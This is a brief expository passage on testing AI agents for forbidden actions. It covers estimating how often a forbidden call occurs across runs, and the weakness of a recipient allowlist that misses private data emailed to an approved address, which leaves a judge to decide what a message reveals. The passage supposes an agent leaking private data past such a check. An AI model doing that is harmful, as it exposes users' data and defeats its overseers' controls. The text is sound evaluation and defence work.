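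The agent may still behave differently on the next run, so a tester has to estimate how often the forbidden call occurs. Someone must also write the rule in advance. Sending an email can be what the user asked for or a leak of private data, depending on the recipient and the content. A rule that lists approved recipients is easy to check but misses private data sent to an approved address. Detecting that requires deciding what the message reveals, which may again need a judge.
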